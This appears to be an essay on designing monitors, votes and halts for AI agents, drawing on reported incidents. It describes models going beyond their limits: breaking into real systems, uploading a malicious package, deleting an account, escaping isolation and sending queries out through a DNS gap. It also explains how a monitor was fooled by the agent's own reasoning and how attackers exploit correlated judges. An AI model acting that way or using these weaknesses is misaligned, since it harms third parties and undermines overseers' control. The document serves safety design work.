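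This result suggests a simple comparator. A fresh copy of the same model judges each piece of evidence alone, and the agent must stop if the copy's judgment keeps contradicting the agent's. Although both channels use the same model, much of the shared cause of error was the accumulated history, which a designer can withhold from the second channel. The check is useful only if the copies call outputs real far less often when the system is simulated than when it is real. Otherwise, it would stop legitimate exercises too.

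However, recognising the evidence was not enough to change what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11 to about 88 percent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, as before. A single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

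Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. A comparator that checked only whether the system was real would have found no disagreement. When Anthropic re-ran the model with a banner on the system forbidding access, the share of runs in which it touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and in most of that 23 percent it only read data. With an explicit prohibition from the operator, the share fell to zero.

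### An agent needs a way to stop

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the task seven more times, then continued exploring and broke into another organisation's machine.

In another incident, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the target on the internet, spent a long time testing whether that internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Anthropic later re-ran this case after adding one command to the instructions, which let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns in every run that started just after the target shut down, but within ten turns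 in only 40 percent of runs that started when it was debating whether the internet was real.

These are re-runs of a single transcript, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They still support the design rule that an automatic system should be able to reach its safe state early. A system that cannot reach it will keep acting on doubtful evidence, and a way out works better if the system can take it early on. Reminders also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

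### When the monitor reads the agent's reasoning

A second model can check the agent's work and raise an alarm or block an action. Anthropic tested three such monitors, none of which had been running during the exercises, on the records of the incidents. The table shows roughly what share of the steps each would have flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | More than 40% | More than 40% | More than 40% |
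| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Monitor that reviews the record afterwards | 1% | Flagged only once the model had written about the harm | 50% |

The third monitor missed nearly all of the Mythos 5 incident because it could read the agent's reasoning. The reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

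This is a common-cause failure that spreads through text. The agent's mistaken belief became part of the monitor's input, so the monitor made the same error. Removing the reasoning from that input would not always work. In the research model's case, the commands and results alone did not make the harm clear, and the monitor reacted only because the model eventually recognised a real company and wrote about it. A designer can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This covers both cases, but it produces more false alarms and needs roughly twice the computing.

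The classifiers in the first row caught everything, but they would have been useless in these exercises. The instructions alone were enough to trigger them, and they flagged many steps the models took before reaching the internet, when the models were doing what the exercise asked. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in such tests because they flag so much.

The effect of a given flag rate also depends on how the system responds to a flag. If each step had an independent 7 percent chance of being flagged, a monitor that halted the agent at the first flag would almost certainly stop it within 100 steps. Auto mode refuses only the flagged action and lets the agent try another, and it asks the user to decide only after three refusals in a row, so a 7 percent flag rate may achieve little there. But with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 steps, halting at the first flag would stop about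 86 percent of harmless tasks that run for 2,000 steps, which was about the length of the longest incident.

### How many votes do several models have?

A designer could ask three models whether an action is safe and follow the majority. This works only if the models do not make the same mistakes, as the frozen vanes did on the Airbus flights.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on a task of screening job applicants. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Counting only these cases prevents two good models from appearing related merely because both answer most questions correctly. On one set of questions, models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

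The correlation was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. The strongest available judges may therefore add the least to each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses correct answers and the probabilities the models assign. It also found that a model used as a judge tends to favour models whose mistakes resemble its own.

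Part of this agreement may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models tend to pick them. This helps explain the result but makes little difference to voting, because if every model gives the same wrong answer to a question, the majority is wrong whether or not the models share a flaw.

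A formula from statistics shows how much a vote loses. If n judges have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, the average of their votes is only as steady as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r = 0 this is n, and with r = 1 it is 1. Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4 judges.

| Judges | Effective votes, r = 0.3 | Effective votes, r = 0.6 |
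|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from three judges to ten adds about a fifth of a vote and more than triples the cost.

The 60 percent agreement in the study is not a correlation of 0.6. On a yes-or-no question, two judges that both err always give the same wrong answer, so a designer has to measure how often both err at once. If each judge is wrong in 10 percent of cases, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases when their errors are independent and in 6.4 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

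Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and that in 60 percent of cases they all give the same answer for a shared reason and otherwise judge independently. The majority is then wrong in 7.1 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent if the judges were always independent. Three weaker judges that are each wrong 15 percent of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1, do about equally well at 7.0 percent. Using more varied judges can therefore make up for a considerable loss of individual accuracy.

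Repeated decisions by one model may also be correlated. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 percent of runs. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

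Polling several models does provide a real check, but it yields far fewer independent votes than the number of models suggests. Three copies of one model that read the same misleading transcript are close to a single vote. Using models from different developers helps, and so does giving each judge different evidence, as the experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5 shows.

### A cheap check first, then a stronger one

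Running several strong models on every action takes a lot of compute, so many operators use two stages. A classifier that needs little compute examines every action and refers suspicious ones to a stronger model.

Suppose a cheap classifier refers 98 percent of harmful cases and 5 percent of harmless ones to a stronger classifier, which blocks 95 percent of the harmful cases it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Together they block 93.1 percent of harmful cases (0.98 × 0.95) and 0.1 percent of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.02). If the stronger classifier costs 20 times as much to run per case, the average cost of using both is about twice that of the cheap one alone and a tenth that of running the stronger one on every case.

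The arrangement works like a both-of-two rule, in which both stages must flag a case, so the misses of the two stages add up. Even a very good second stage can't catch a case that the first stage fails to flag, because it never receives that case. The first stage should therefore be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms, because a false alarm there only uses extra computation.

Anthropic used this method to search for further incidents. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 2 percent) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

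Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four successes are too few to establish a low miss rate. Even if the incidents were independent, a search that missed 30 percent of them would still find all four about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). These four were also alike, since one partner built all the exercises they came from. An earlier, much smaller search missed the fourth incident because it never examined the transcripts that contained it, and a second stage cannot correct such a miss.

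OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and refer concerns to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff responsible, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

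This last rule determines what happens when the second stage cannot reach an answer. At OpenAI, an unresolved alert leads to a halt, which makes sense because a paused computing job can resume the next morning. In Baltimore County, an unreviewed alert was supposed to lead to no action, which also makes sense because a police response could end in a shooting that cannot be undone.

### One signal for a halt, two for an act that cannot be undone

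The contrast suggests a general rule that one signal is enough for an intervention that does little harm and can be reversed, while an irreversible one needs independent confirmation. This rule follows from the threshold used for weighted votes. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless halt, odds of danger of 1 to 1,000 justify halting. If a false intervention does as much harm as a miss, the danger has to be more likely than not, and one imperfect detector can seldom show that for a rare event.

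OpenAI's research systems now follow the first half of this rule. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then cut its training of advanced models off from the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the resulting safeguards. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls the security staff and stops the job automatically, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

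OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. Stopping on failure suits a training job, which is safe when it stops, but would not suit a fly-by-wire aircraft. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily and does not recheck them continuously. OpenAI is trying to remove it.

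日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Compared with that wait, 35 seconds is negligible. An automatic halt on one signal removes the human decision, which was the slow step.

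The rule's first weakness is that false halts can create a lot of work, even if each one takes little effort to resolve. If a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and falsely halts 1 percent of them, somebody has to examine 100 false alarms daily. Over time, reviewers may start to approve restarts without looking, or ask for a higher threshold. A halt can also do damage if it interrupts a task halfway, for example while an agent is moving records from one database to another.

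Reversibility also depends on whose loss one counts. A service can unblock a reply or reopen an account within minutes of a complaint, but a person who needed the reply in an emergency, or lost a week of business while the account was closed, cannot recover that time. Operators can reduce this harm by suspending an account first and deleting it only after a review, much as a car brakes gently before it brakes fully.

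An agent may also misjudge which of its own acts are reversible. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it, so removing it did not fully reverse the upload. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 partway through, it defended registering an account under a throwaway address, its next step, by saying that this was not itself the harmful act. A chain of small steps can lead to an irreversible one without any step seeming to need confirmation. People should decide in advance which acts need confirmation, including steps that are harmless in themselves but don't belong in the task.

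Waiting for confirmation can itself cause irreversible harm, as it did at Tempe. If there had been a gun at Kenwood High School, every minute of review would have mattered. The reviewers there needed no more than two minutes, a short delay compared with the 17 minutes between the cancellation and the arrival of the police. When confirmation is that fast, the case for requiring it before an armed response is strong. When it takes longer than the danger allows, a partial measure, such as locking doors and sending an unarmed member of staff to a camera with a better view, is better than either waiting or sending an armed response.

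### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

A nuclear launch can't be reversed, so US warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor before they report a nuclear attack with high confidence. Satellites detect the infrared light from rocket engines soon after launch, and radars on the ground later detect the missiles in flight. Planners call this dual phenomenology, because the sensors depend on different physical phenomena.

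On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines and reported five missiles launched from the United States. More satellites of the same design might have made the same mistake, but radar does not respond to sunlight. Before any radar could settle the matter, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly on a plausibility check that a real first strike would be unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Radar later showed no missiles.

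A warning system with two kinds of sensor can still display false data. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. Waiting for radar confirmation also uses up a considerable part of the time left for a decision, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries and radar cannot detect it until it has risen above the horizon.

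Two language models that read the same transcript can make the same mistake, like two satellites looking at the same clouds. A network equipment record of whether traffic has left the isolated system is more like the radar, because it does not depend on the agent's judgment or output. In the Anthropic incidents, checking such a record could have settled within minutes a question that one model reasoned about at length and got wrong.

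### Where the comparison with sensors breaks down

Sensor vanes freeze by accident, but people who want to misuse an AI system choose their inputs and can keep trying until one works. If a panel of models lets through one harmful request in 10,000, that may be excellent for ordinary traffic. But somebody who can send 10,000 different requests has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and a better chance if they learn from each refusal. An attacker may also look for an input that misleads every model on the panel, so the correlation between the models' errors on ordinary questions will understate the danger.

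Failure rates are also much less certain for AI systems than in aviation. The figures for 737 vanes came from a long record with broadly similar equipment, but developers replace AI models within months, and each new model starts with no record. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misconduct as severe as that of Mythos 5, because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the system was real or simulated. In a later simulation of such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

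Operators often know something about a detector's false alarms but not about what it misses. Omnilert's figures, for example, include the share of alerts that required the police, but not the number of guns that the software missed. The inspector general also found no bias in the system, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Image software can make more errors with some people than with others even when race and gender are not among its inputs. Showing whether this software does would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

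The most fundamental difference from a sensor reading is that an AI system's judgment often can't be checked against a physical law. A fixed limit could have rejected the Ethiopian vane's reading, but no such limit can rule out that the internet an agent sees is simulated. An agent that expects a simulation can dismiss any further evidence that its environment is real as part of a more elaborate simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 treated them as actors in the exercise.

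Designers can partly replace physical limits with checks against facts outside the model. A list of permitted machines would have excluded every real target in the four incidents, whatever the models believed about the internet. Permission is even easier to check because it is recorded. Opus 4.7 initially claimed authorisation in 75 percent of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. Software can require a named grant of permission before an attack begins and check it against the records without relying on the model.
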